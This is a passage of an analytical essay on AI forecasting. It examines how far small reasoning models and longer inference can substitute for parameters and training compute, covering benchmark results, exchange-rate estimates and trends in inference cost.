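| VibeThinker-1.5B (November 2025) | 1.5 billion | Distillation, reinforcement learning | – (limit 40,000) | 74.4 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 46.7 |
| OpenReasoning-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Distillation | – | 45.6 | 31.5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model | 1.5 billion | Distillation | about 10,000 to 13,000 (AIME) | 22.7 | 13.6 | 12.8 | 15.9 |
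| MobileLLM-R1-950M (September 2025) | 0.95 billion | Own base model, further training for reasoning | – | 16.3 | – | 19.9 | – |

In distillation, a small model trains on text that a larger model generated. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems many times, and the trainer rewards the attempts that succeed.

### The newest models

Nanbeige4.2-3B, from a lab at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, has about 4 billion parameters. The "3B" in its name excludes the vocabulary table. According to the lab's report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the model scored 82.8% on the February 2026 HMMT, compared with 69.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and 51.5% for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

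After fine-tuning, the model averaged 25,905 tokens per LiveCodeBench problem and solved 65.5% of the problems. Two rounds of reinforcement learning cut the average to 15,182 tokens and raised the score to 72.1%. The share of answers that broke the required format or overran the length limit also fell, from 6.5% to zero, which suggests that some of the extra length had been repetition. The lab then gave each problem a length budget equal to the median length of the model's earlier correct answers, and reduced the reward for longer attempts. The reduction was larger on problems the model usually solved, so the model could still reason at length about hard ones.

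Nanbeige4.2-3B also sends each token through its layers twice, which roughly doubles the arithmetic per parameter. The genome anchor combines few parameters with a great deal of computation, and matching it would take an increase of about five orders of magnitude. The lab found that more passes improved the model only slightly, slowed training a lot and made it less stable. This is only one lab's experiment, but it fits Cotra's doubt about whether standard training works when a few parameters control a very large computation.

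VibeThinker-3B, from Sina Weibo, does better on mathematics and code. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that it scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME. DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 94.2%, and Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion, scored 93.3%. On LiveCodeBench, VibeThinker-3B scored 80.2%, DeepSeek 80.8% and Kimi 85.0%.

The developers started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an Alibaba coding model, and had larger teacher models write several solutions to each training problem. A second round of fine-tuning used only solutions longer than 5,000 tokens, on problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong in at least six of eight attempts. During reinforcement learning, the developers allowed 64,000 tokens of context from the start, because a tighter early limit had taught the model to cut its reasoning short.

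As with VibeThinker-1.5B, the mathematics scores are averages of many single attempts. But the AIME has only 30 problems a year, each worth 3.3 points, so a lead of a point or two over a much larger model means little.

The developers also report a higher score of 97.1% on the 2026 AIME, obtained with a different method. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, picks out five important claims from each and tries to refute them. It then chooses the answer whose solutions hold up best. This method uses at least 32 times the compute of a single trace.

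Comparisons between developers' tables are also uncertain. Qwen3.5-4B scores 62.0% on LiveCodeBench v6 in VibeThinker-3B's table and 55.8% in Nanbeige's, a gap larger than many of the differences that developers use to rank their models.

The Weibo team tested VibeThinker-3B on eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. It passed 123 of 128 first submissions, compared with 128 for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 111 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The recent dates make memorisation less likely than with an older benchmark. But the 128 submissions cover only 32 different problems, each attempted four times. The ranking is also odd, because the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 came last of 14 models even though it beats VibeThinker-3B by five points on LiveCodeBench. The contests are good evidence that VibeThinker-3B can solve new short problems, but weak evidence that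 it programs better than the large models ranked below it.

### VibeThinker-1.5B

The earlier VibeThinker-1.5B, released in November 2025, is close in size to the worked example in the previous section. Xu and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Without adding parameters, their training raised its score from 6.7% to 80.3% on the 2024 AIME, from 4.3% to 74.4% on the 2025 AIME, from 0.6% to 50.4% on the HMMT, and from zero to 51.1% on LiveCodeBench v6.

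In the first of two training phases, the model learned to imitate worked solutions. The developers saved copies of it during this phase and tested each one on problems in algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. For each subject, they kept the copy most likely to get at least one correct answer in several attempts, even if another copy did better on a single attempt. They then averaged the parameters of the four copies to make one model. They expected the second phase to improve a model more if it started with many ways of reaching an answer.

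The second phase was reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem several times, and the trainers gave most weight to problems that it solved about half the time. If p is the share of correct attempts, the weight is

w = exp(−λ × D), where D = p × ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.5)

D is the distance between the model's success rate, p, and an even chance. It is zero when p is 0.5 and rises to 0.69 when the model always succeeds or always fails. The constant λ sets how sharply the weight falls as D grows. With λ at 1, a problem solved half the time has a weight of 1, and one solved 90% of the time has a weight of about 0.69. The model trained on mathematics first and then on code.

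Both phases together took about 3,900 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $7,800 at $2 an hour. The developers estimate that the same stages cost $294,000 for DeepSeek-R1 and $535,000 for MiniMax-M1. None of these figures includes pretraining the base model, and the $7,800 also excludes the compute that larger models used to write the training solutions.

The small model scored slightly higher than the original DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on all three mathematics contests. R1 scored 79.8% and 70.0% on the two AIMEs and 41.7% on the HMMT. R1 did much better outside mathematics, scoring 65.9% against 55.9% on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench and 71.5% against 46.7% on GPQA Diamond. The developers attribute the coding gap to the small model's base model, which was trained mostly on mathematics. VibeThinker-3B, whose base model was built for code, scored much higher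 on coding, which fits that explanation. The comparison on LiveCodeBench v6 is harder to interpret because the developers used 131 problems, while some of the other models may have been tested on a larger set of 454, on which scores are generally higher.

AIME problems and their solutions go online soon after each contest, so a high score can partly reflect memorization. *The Price of Thinking* tested Claude Sonnet and found two problems that were probably in its training data. Xu and colleagues reply that Alibaba released the base model they used in September 2024, before the 2025 contests. However, they did their own training later, mostly on public datasets that could have included 2025 problems.

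VibeThinker's developers removed training examples that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test problem. This catches copied problems but would miss one that had been reworded or translated. The scores are somewhat reassuring. VibeThinker-1.5B scored 5.9 points lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.8 points lower, so the small model shows no special advantage on the older exam. VibeThinker-3B did slightly better on the 2026 AIME than on the 2025 one. Leaked problems may have added a few points, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 4.3% to 74.4%.

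VibeThinker-1.5B's 95.0% on MATH-500 is weaker evidence than its results on newer contests. Other researchers have argued that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B saw the test's problems during training, though Xu and colleagues doubt that this explains the gains from reinforcement learning.

The scores of other models this size depend heavily on training. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model scored 22.7% on the 2025 AIME, even though Yoshihara and colleagues found that models of this kind write more than 10,000 tokens per problem. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-1.5B scored 45.6% on the 2025 AIME, 55.5% on the 2024 AIME and 31.5% on the HMMT.

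Giving the model tools helps somewhat. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, trained models to stop partway through their reasoning, run a short program and continue with the result. They took solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and used a second DeepSeek model to replace the hardest calculations with code. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with an extra reward for using code. Attempts at complex problems averaged 24,000 tokens and about 27 program runs. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 59.6%, 48.1% and 40.2% on the same three contests, between 2.5 and 8.7 points above OpenReasoning-1.5B.

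The models in that comparison also differ in size and training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tools. VibeThinker-1.5B did better on all three contests without running any code. Almost all of these models also learned from solutions that much larger models wrote. Their scores show that 1.5 billion parameters can hold the skill, but training small models alone might not have produced it.

### Models near the genome's size

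Three developers have released models with close to 7.5e8 parameters, and these models perform much worse. The 0.95-billion-parameter model in *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) solved 74.0% of MATH-500 but only 15.5% of the 2024 AIME, 16.3% of the 2025 AIME and 19.9% of LiveCodeBench v6. The 360-million-parameter version solved 28.4% of MATH-500, and the 140-million-parameter version solved 6.2%. The developers could not get reliable AIME scores for models below 400 million parameters.

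Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B is the model closest in size to the genome figure. Artificial Analysis, an outside company, gave it 9 points on an index that combines several tests, compared with 16 for the 2-billion-parameter version, 27 for the 4-billion and 32 for the 9-billion (*Qwen3.5 small models*, 2026). The 0.8-billion model wrote about 230 million tokens to complete the tests, while Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter flagship needed 86 million, but reasoning at length didn't bring its score close to those of the larger versions.

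Changes in training might raise these scores considerably. *Falcon-H1-Tiny* (Technology Innovation Institute, 2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model pretrained directly on long reasoning traces, instead of on general text with reasoning added later. It compares the two approaches in models with 90 million parameters, about an eighth of the genome figure. The model pretrained on reasoning solved 9 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, and the conventional one solved 2. Both counts are generous, because a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was right, and the results come from each model's best checkpoint. They are better evidence that pretraining on reasoning works better than the conventional method than that a 90-million-parameter model can solve a third of the AIME.

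The weak results at 0.8 and 0.95 billion parameters are little evidence against the genome anchor unless one takes its parameter count literally. VibeThinker-1.5B has twice as many parameters as the genome has bytes and VibeThinker-3B has four times as many, both well within the factor of ten that Cotra's method leaves uncertain. But the strong results so far come from models a few times larger than the genome, so they don't show that models of exactly its size can solve hard problems.

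### Where long reasoning helps less

Both VibeThinker models do much better at mathematics than at GPQA Diamond. The smaller one scored 80.3% on the 2024 AIME and 46.7% on GPQA, and the larger one scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME and 70.2% on GPQA. Checking the claims in 32 solutions per question raised the larger model's GPQA score only to 72.9%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 87.6%. To explain the gap, Xu and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning fits into few parameters because it consists of a small set of reusable methods, such as searching, checking constraints and correcting errors, while knowledge of the world takes more parameters because it consists of many separate facts.

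Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model of about the same size, complicates this picture by scoring 87.4% on GPQA. Its developers pretrained it on 28 trillion tokens and increased the share of mathematics, code and synthetic questions and answers. Before any reasoning training, the base model scored 53.3%, compared with 36.2% for its predecessor. GPQA has been public since 2023, so some of the gain may come from exposure to its questions. The test is also multiple choice and requires scientific reasoning as well as recall, so a model could score highly while knowing relatively few facts.

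The result is clearer on tests of plain recall, where small models score far below larger ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual questions to estimate how many parameters a model has. On its questions, three Alibaba models with 0.5 to 0.8 billion parameters scored between 11% and 17%, while NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano scored 45%, its 120-billion Nemotron 3 Super 61% and the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra 70%. On Artificial Analysis's own factual test, Qwen3.5-4B answered 12.8% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 80% of the rest and declined or partly answered the others. Longer reasoning can help a model draw conclusions from facts it has learned, but it can't supply facts that the model didn't store in training.

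Reasoning at length doesn't help on some reasoning tasks either. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) tested whether models can judge if a conclusion follows from two premises. Without a reasoning trace, Qwen3-0.6B called nearly every argument valid, which was right 62.5% of the time under one of the test's two scoring rules. With reasoning, it scored between 60% and 62%. It caught a few of the invalid arguments (at most 15%) but also rejected some valid ones.

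*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar result for spatial questions about images. Qwen3.5-2B scored 49.0% with and without reasoning, and reasoning lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score from 58.6% to 54.0%. It also lowered the 35-billion-parameter version's score, from 67.0% to 64.4%, so the problem isn't confined to small models. If a model misreads the picture, reasoning about it at length won't correct the error.

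Even within mathematics, scores fall as problems get harder. VibeThinker-1.5B scores 95.0% on MATH-500, 74.4% on the 2025 AIME and 50.4% on the HMMT. The smaller MobileLLM-R1 drops more steeply, from 74.0% on MATH-500 to 16.3% on the 2025 AIME.

Nanbeige4.2-3B scored well below its mathematics results on long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row and reacts to the results. It solved 46.9% of the software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro, 44.1% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 21.1% of the document questions in OfficeQA-Pro. It still beat the larger Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B on all three tests.

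*Nanbeige4.2-3B* attributes many of the failures in agentic work to problems other than bad reasoning. The model would repeat itself, produce badly formed output or fail to stop, any of which could derail a task halfway through. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, the lab kept to fairly easy tasks with few steps, because a model of this size learned more, and more stably, from them than from harder or longer ones. It also rewarded individual actions as well as the final outcome.

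## How far can extra tokens replace parameters and training?

A developer who wants a certain test score can train a large model that answers briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. The best recent estimate for reasoning models is that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 14 times as many tokens per question. Each token takes less compute on the smaller model, so runtime compute per question rises by a factor of perhaps 4.5. The trade works only over a limited range, and best on problems that a model can solve step by step.

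### Estimates from before reasoning models

In 2021, Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. His programs worked like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. A neural network suggests promising moves, and a search routine looks ahead, running the network once for every position it examines. More training can therefore make a program play better, and so can examining more positions before each move.

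Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended Jones's experiments for Epoch AI. Weak programs needed about 40 times more search to make up for ten times less training, while strong programs needed only 13 times more search to make up for 40 times less training. Near perfect play, neither a better network nor a longer search could replace the other.

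They also estimated how far other techniques can shift compute between training and use. The table gives their widest range for each technique, in orders of magnitude.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in compute per use |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance of model size and training data | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Removing the least useful parameters (pruning) | about 1 | about 1 |
| Searching ahead in a game | 1.6 | 1.6 |
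| Sampling many answers that are costly to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Sampling many answers that are cheap to check | 3 | 6 |

The last row applies to tasks such as writing code that must pass automatic tests, where a model can make a million attempts and keep one that works. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in that row because they extended their curve over twice the range of the data.

They concluded that, for most language tasks, 1 to 2 orders of magnitude more compute per use could save about 1 order of magnitude of training compute. The exception was tasks that need particular facts, which fits the poor recall of small reasoning models. They expected that some techniques could be combined, but that the total trade would not exceed 3 or 4 orders of magnitude. The table omits reasoning traces, the technique behind today's small reasoning models, because they had too little data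 to estimate a range.

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) turned such estimates into a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of extra runtime compute counts as 0.7 of an order of magnitude of extra pretraining compute. By this rule, a model trained on 1e24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would perform like one trained on about 6e26 FLOP. Ord later gave a range instead in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), where 10 times the runtime compute is worth between 3 and 10 times the pretraining compute.

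### The exchange rate for reasoning models

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated the rate from published test results, mostly for reasoning models. He did the work as a fellow with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had proposed an international cap on training compute. He wanted to know whether developers could get around such a cap by running small models for longer.

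He grouped models by training compute and by the number of tokens they wrote on a benchmark. He averaged the ten best scores in each combination, then drew a line through the averages for each training group. On GPQA Diamond, the lines reached a score of 0.70 at 111,300 tokens for the group he labels "10e25" FLOP and at 1.6 million tokens for the "10e24" group. These are totals for the whole test, or about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question if the evaluator asked each of the 198 questions once.

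The two totals differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, which would put the lower group at 2.8 million tokens. The size of the training gap is also uncertain. His labels are a factor of ten apart, but his appendix describes groups only half an order of magnitude wide, so there should be another group between these two. If the two groups were adjacent, 14 times more tokens would reduce training compute by a factor of only about 3, and a tenfold reduction would take around 200 times more tokens. The calculations below use the tenfold gap in the labels.

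The rate is also approximate for other reasons. Outside researchers have to estimate the training compute of most closed models. The groups mix models of different ages, and newer models score higher with the same number of tokens. Some models in the lower group may have learned from the outputs of larger ones, which would make them look stronger than their own training compute implies. On a test of reasoning over long documents, he found that models trained on 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP needed about ten times more tokens than those trained on 1e24 to 1e25.

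These estimates compare total training compute, most of which has usually gone into pretraining. Ord also examined reinforcement learning, using a chart OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more runtime compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He inferred that matching 100 times more runtime compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra tokens are often cheaper on problems a model can already sometimes solve. But the 10,000 figure is very uncertain, because the chart has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and training methods have probably improved since.

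### What the trade does to runtime compute

Writing fourteen times more tokens takes less than fourteen times more compute, because the model that writes them is smaller. How much smaller depends on how the developer divided the training compute between parameters and data.

Training a transformer takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, and running it takes about 2. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which imply that training is most efficient with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. On that recipe the training compute is

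6 × P × 20P = 120 × P²

Ten times less training compute therefore means √10, or about 3.2, times fewer parameters. The runtime compute for the same score changes by

14.4 / 3.2 ≈ 4.5

So the smaller model uses about 4.5 times more FLOP per question. Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude would make it about 8 times more. Villalobos and Atkinson provide some independent support for the square relationship between training compute and compute per forward pass. They found that among language models published since 2012, one pass usually takes about the square root of the training compute, though this varies a lot. GPT-3, for example, took 3e23 FLOP to train and takes 3e11 per pass.

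Ruiloba Portilla's result, converted from tokens to compute, implies that a tenfold saving in training takes about 0.66 orders of magnitude more runtime compute. That is below the range of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude from Villalobos and Atkinson. He considers his result consistent with their range, but his figure is for tokens and theirs is for compute. Reasoning traces may use runtime compute more effectively than the older techniques, or the mix of models in his groups may make the smaller ones look better than they are.

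The factor of 4.5 depends heavily on the Chinchilla recipe, which developers often don't follow. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, note that Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion. When all the models in a family are trained on the same number of tokens, training compute grows in proportion to P, so a tenfold saving in training compute means ten times fewer parameters. Sparse models depart from the recipe in the opposite direction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times more training compute than gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). The table applies the same 14.4-fold increase in tokens to each case.

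| How the two models differ | Parameters per token in the smaller model | Runtime compute for the same score |
|---|---|---|
| In size, with the same training data | 10 times fewer | 1.4 times more |
| In size, with data in proportion (the Chinchilla recipe) | 3.2 times fewer | 4.5 times more |
| As gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b do | 1.4 times fewer | 10 times more |
| In training data, with the same size | the same | 14 times more |

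The last row also describes a developer who saves compute by doing less reinforcement learning, since that doesn't change the number of parameters.

A model with few parameters may have had a lot of training. Nanbeige4.2-3B was pretrained on 28 trillion tokens, or 7,000 per parameter, which took at least 6.7e23 FLOP. Under the Chinchilla recipe, the same compute would have trained a model with about 75 billion parameters. Nanbeige4.2-3B's scores are therefore evidence that long training and long reasoning together can replace parameters, but they don't show that long reasoning replaces training.

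Sardana and colleagues explain why developers train small models for so long. If a developer expects a 13-billion-parameter model to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime, training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data to the same quality cuts the total compute by 17%. The developer uses more compute in training to save it at runtime, which is the reverse of the trade with reasoning traces. According to Ruiloba Portilla, models are shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size the Chinchilla recipe recommends.

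Heavy use can quickly cancel a saving in training compute. Suppose one developer trains a model with 1e25 FLOP and another trains a smaller one with 1e24, both following the Chinchilla recipe, so that the models have about 290 and 91 billion parameters. If the larger model uses 560 tokens per question and the smaller one uses 8,100, the smaller model needs about 1.2e15 more FLOP per question. After roughly 8 billion questions, this extra compute equals the 9e24 FLOP saved in training. A service with 300 million users who each send one query a day, an example from Villalobos and Atkinson, would reach that point in 26 days.

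### Attention and waiting time

The calculation so far leaves out the compute for attention, which grows with the square of the trace's length. For a model like Qwen2.5-1.5B, attention adds about 23% to the compute for an 8,100-token trace and almost nothing for a 560-token one, so the factor of 4.5 becomes about 5.5. On harder problems, where the larger model might need 2,100 tokens and the smaller one 30,000, attention would add 86% to the smaller model's compute, and the factor would rise to about 8.

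*InftyThink* (2025) reports that the attention term, which grows with the square of trace length, dominates total inference compute in small models, but in larger models only for extremely long traces. The paper proposes splitting a long line of reasoning into several shorter segments. Five equal segments use a fifth of the attention compute of one trace with the same number of tokens. This would cut the 30,000-token example from 1.7e14 FLOP to about 1.1e14, not counting any text the model carries over from one segment to the next. At equal FLOP, the segmented method scored higher than ordinary reasoning, and the advantage was largest for the smaller models.

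*Kinetics* (2025) also counts the time that chips spend reading memory. It concludes that earlier research "significantly overestimated" small models and that extra runtime compute helps more in models above a certain size. Erdil's finding that time per token grows with about the square root of model size allows a rough estimate of the effect. A model with 3.2 times fewer parameters writes each token about 1.8 times faster, so a trace 14 times as long takes about 8 times as long to write. For anyone paying for chips by the hour or waiting for the answer, the small model therefore compares less favorably than the FLOP count implies.

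### Comparisons at equal compute

A more direct test is to give models of different sizes the same total compute and compare their scores. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this for repeated sampling in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They collected 106 language models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 they had trained themselves on far more text than the Chinchilla recipe recommends.

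In the main comparison, every model had the same training compute, 2.56e19 FLOP, and the same runtime budget, 2e9 FLOP per token. A model could use its budget for several attempts at a problem and succeeded if any of them was right. The budget allowed about 27 attempts for a model with 37 million parameters and only one for a model with 901 million.

Small models with long training scored higher than larger models on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for a 455-million-parameter model sized by the Chinchilla approach. On simple arithmetic reasoning, the 37-million-parameter model scored 57.9% and a 901-million-parameter model scored 18.4%. The small models also scored higher after further training on three of the tasks, though in one case the gap was only 66.8% to 57.6%.

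These results favour small models more than ordinary use would. Any correct attempt counted as a success, with no allowance for the work of identifying it. At this training budget, the 901-million-parameter models saw only about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of the Chinchilla ratio, so they were weak baselines for the five tasks where they were used. LAMBADA, where the larger model had the recommended amount of data, is the fairest of the eight. Many of the other scores were tiny, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of school science questions. The experiment also used repeated short attempts rather than a single long trace, so it doesn't show how a model with 7.5e8 parameters would do if it reasoned at length on a fixed budget.

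*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), an older study of much larger models, compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 that used extra runtime compute with a model about 14 times larger that used none. Extra runtime compute was often the better choice when the model would answer few questions relative to its pretraining. When it would answer many, extra runtime compute was better only for easy questions. This fits the break-even calculation above, in which the compute saved by a smaller training run is used up as the model answers more questions.

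### Where extra tokens stop helping

Ruiloba Portilla found that scores on four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and the AIME, level off as models write more tokens. This held for models from every half-year he examined. In most periods, the model that wrote the most tokens did not get the best score. But the number of tokens at which scores peak has been growing, most steadily on the AIME and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher.

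The point at which tokens stop helping depends on the model and the task. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, with settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as much as the smaller one's for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to gain more on the harder benchmarks. He compared only one pair of models and calculated each model's gain from only two of the settings, so the exact ratios mean little.

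In repeated sampling, the reason for a ceiling is simple. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 64 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 47%, but no number of attempts helps if the chance is zero. More sampling therefore raises the total score only until the model has solved the problems it can occasionally solve. The score stops rising sooner if nobody can check the answers. Villalobos and Atkinson looked at AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote many programs for each problem but could submit only ten. Its score levelled off after a certain number of samples because the method for choosing among them didn't reliably pick the best.

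Among agents that write software, runs that used more tokens were not more successful, and token use varied widely between runs, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). This is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it may seem, because agents that are stuck keep working, so long runs include many of the hardest cases. Stopping those runs early might have made the results worse.

Tests that only change the maximum length of an answer can also mislead. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers, which the shorter limit had cut off. Raising it again to 4,096 corrected none of 1,319 answers and made one wrong, but the average answer grew by only 2.9 tokens. The model barely used the extra room, so the test can't show whether longer reasoning would have helped.

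Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much runtime compute as o1-mini on the ARC-AGI puzzles without reaching a plateau. But o3 was also a different and better-trained model, so only part of the difference in score came from the extra compute. Ord thinks most current techniques for using more compute with an existing model would stop improving results long before a 10,000-fold increase, and that raising that limit takes further research.

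The limits on training savings also limit how many parameters tokens can replace. If extra tokens can replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute, then on the Chinchilla recipe they can replace a factor of about 30 to 100 in parameters. The genome anchor has 400,000 times fewer parameters than Cotra's neural network anchors, and nobody has measured tokens replacing parameters over a gap anywhere near that large. VibeThinker-1.5B far outscores a DeepSeek model of the same size that also reasons at length, so better training accounts for much of the improvement even at the sizes researchers have tested.

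### Does the cost of long reasoning persist?

Developers can spread the cost of training over all their users, but not the cost of runtime compute. Ord argues that this makes capability from long reasoning very different from capability from pretraining. If a model needs 100 times more runtime compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of it. The first systems that can do a person's job might cost more than employing that person. Users who can pay for more compute will also get better answers, which was not true when everyone used the same model in the same way.

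Epoch AI replies that the cost is temporary, because the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score. Each token from GPT-5.2 cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the overall trend at 5 to 10 times a year. If prices fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

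The most detailed evidence for that trend comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, so their figures include the cost of long reasoning. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, looking only at models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on a mock version of the AIME. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 and 5.3 to 25.9. For SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, they had only 13 data points, and the interval included no decline.

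The price also fell unevenly, by a factor of 31 a year among models with the highest GPQA scores and 1.7 a year among those with the lowest. Some of the decline came from cheaper chips and stronger competition between sellers. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by adjusting for hardware prices and looking at open models, which anyone can host. The remaining decline, a factor of about three a year, is their estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a task.

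Over the same period, however, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, improvement was about half as fast when the cost of the test was held constant.

Ord and Epoch AI can therefore both be right, because last year's performance gets much cheaper even as the best performance gets more expensive each year. The high initial cost matters most for estimating when AI could first do something, while the fall in price determines how soon afterwards many people can use it. Falling prices don't much change the choice between a large model and long reasoning, since better chips and algorithms make both cheaper.

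More recent figures give less support to Epoch AI's position. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices and a measure of capability built from benchmark scores to estimate how prices changed for models of equal quality. The price per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no fall in the last seven months. Gundlach and colleagues found a much faster fall, partly because they follow the cheapest models, while Zhu averages over all the models on sale.

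Zhu could not establish any decline in the cost per completed task. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all the earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman used for their 2026 estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's result leaves the rate of decline open, so it doesn't contradict theirs.

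Ruiloba Portilla's own estimate varies widely with the method. He calculated the cost of running all the tests in Artificial Analysis's index and found that it fell by a median factor of 73 a year. A weighted average of the same data gave a factor of 32,000 a year, and excluding one outlying group reduced that to 27. The figure from Gundlach and colleagues is more reliable than any of these because it is based on more models and includes error estimates.

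Epoch AI expects the fall in prices to slow eventually, partly because it depends on smaller models catching up with larger ones. It suggests that a model with too few parameters probably can't have strong general abilities as an agent, however well its developers distil it. Distilled models also do better on benchmarks than on other work, so the measured price declines may be overstated.

It is unclear where that minimum size lies. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters and found that more data kept helping, even for the smallest at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But the models improved more slowly than the Chinchilla formula predicts, and the study mostly measured their error in predicting text. Ruiloba Portilla cites research by Huang and colleagues which found that models below a certain size never learn rare, complex tasks, however much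 data they see, because common tasks use up their capacity. A small model could therefore keep getting better at predicting average text and still be unable to do rare, complex tasks, and a longer reasoning trace would not supply the missing skill.

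## Does long reasoning lengthen or shorten the effective horizon?

Long reasoning can lengthen or shorten the effective horizon, depending on the training method. A small model that learns to predict each token of an existing trace gets feedback on every token, so its horizon stays short. If the only feedback is a reward at the end, the horizon is the whole trace, which is about 100 minutes at reading speed for 30,000 tokens. Both horizons are far below the 1 to 32 years used in the genome anchor. Results from small reasoning models don't show whether a transformative model would need experiences that long.

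### Why H was so uncertain

Cotra divided the possible values of H into three ranges and treated every order of magnitude within a range as equally likely.

| Range | Shortest H | Longest H | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second | 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 32 seconds |
| Medium | 17 minutes | 1,000,000 seconds (1.7 weeks) | 8.8 hours |
| Long | 8.8 hours (probably a slip for 1.7 weeks) | 1,000,000,000 seconds (32 years) | 1 year |

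She intended each range to span a factor of a thousand, so the range with a median of one year and an upper end of 32 years has to begin at 1.7 weeks. The 8.8 hours in her text is the median of the previous range.

The short range starts at one second, close to the horizon of the shortest problems that machine learning was solving in 2020. The long range ends at 32 years, which is longer than it took our ancestors to grow up and have children. The median of the long range is a million times the median of the short one, while Cotra thought her estimate of the brain's compute might be off by a couple of orders of magnitude.

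She was uncertain for two reasons. She thought networks trained on short horizons could automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of the economically valuable work people did in 2020. For example, a customer-service call lasts a few minutes, but she expected its horizon to be much shorter because the right reply usually depends only on what the customer has just said. However, she doubted that such skills would add up to a transformative model.

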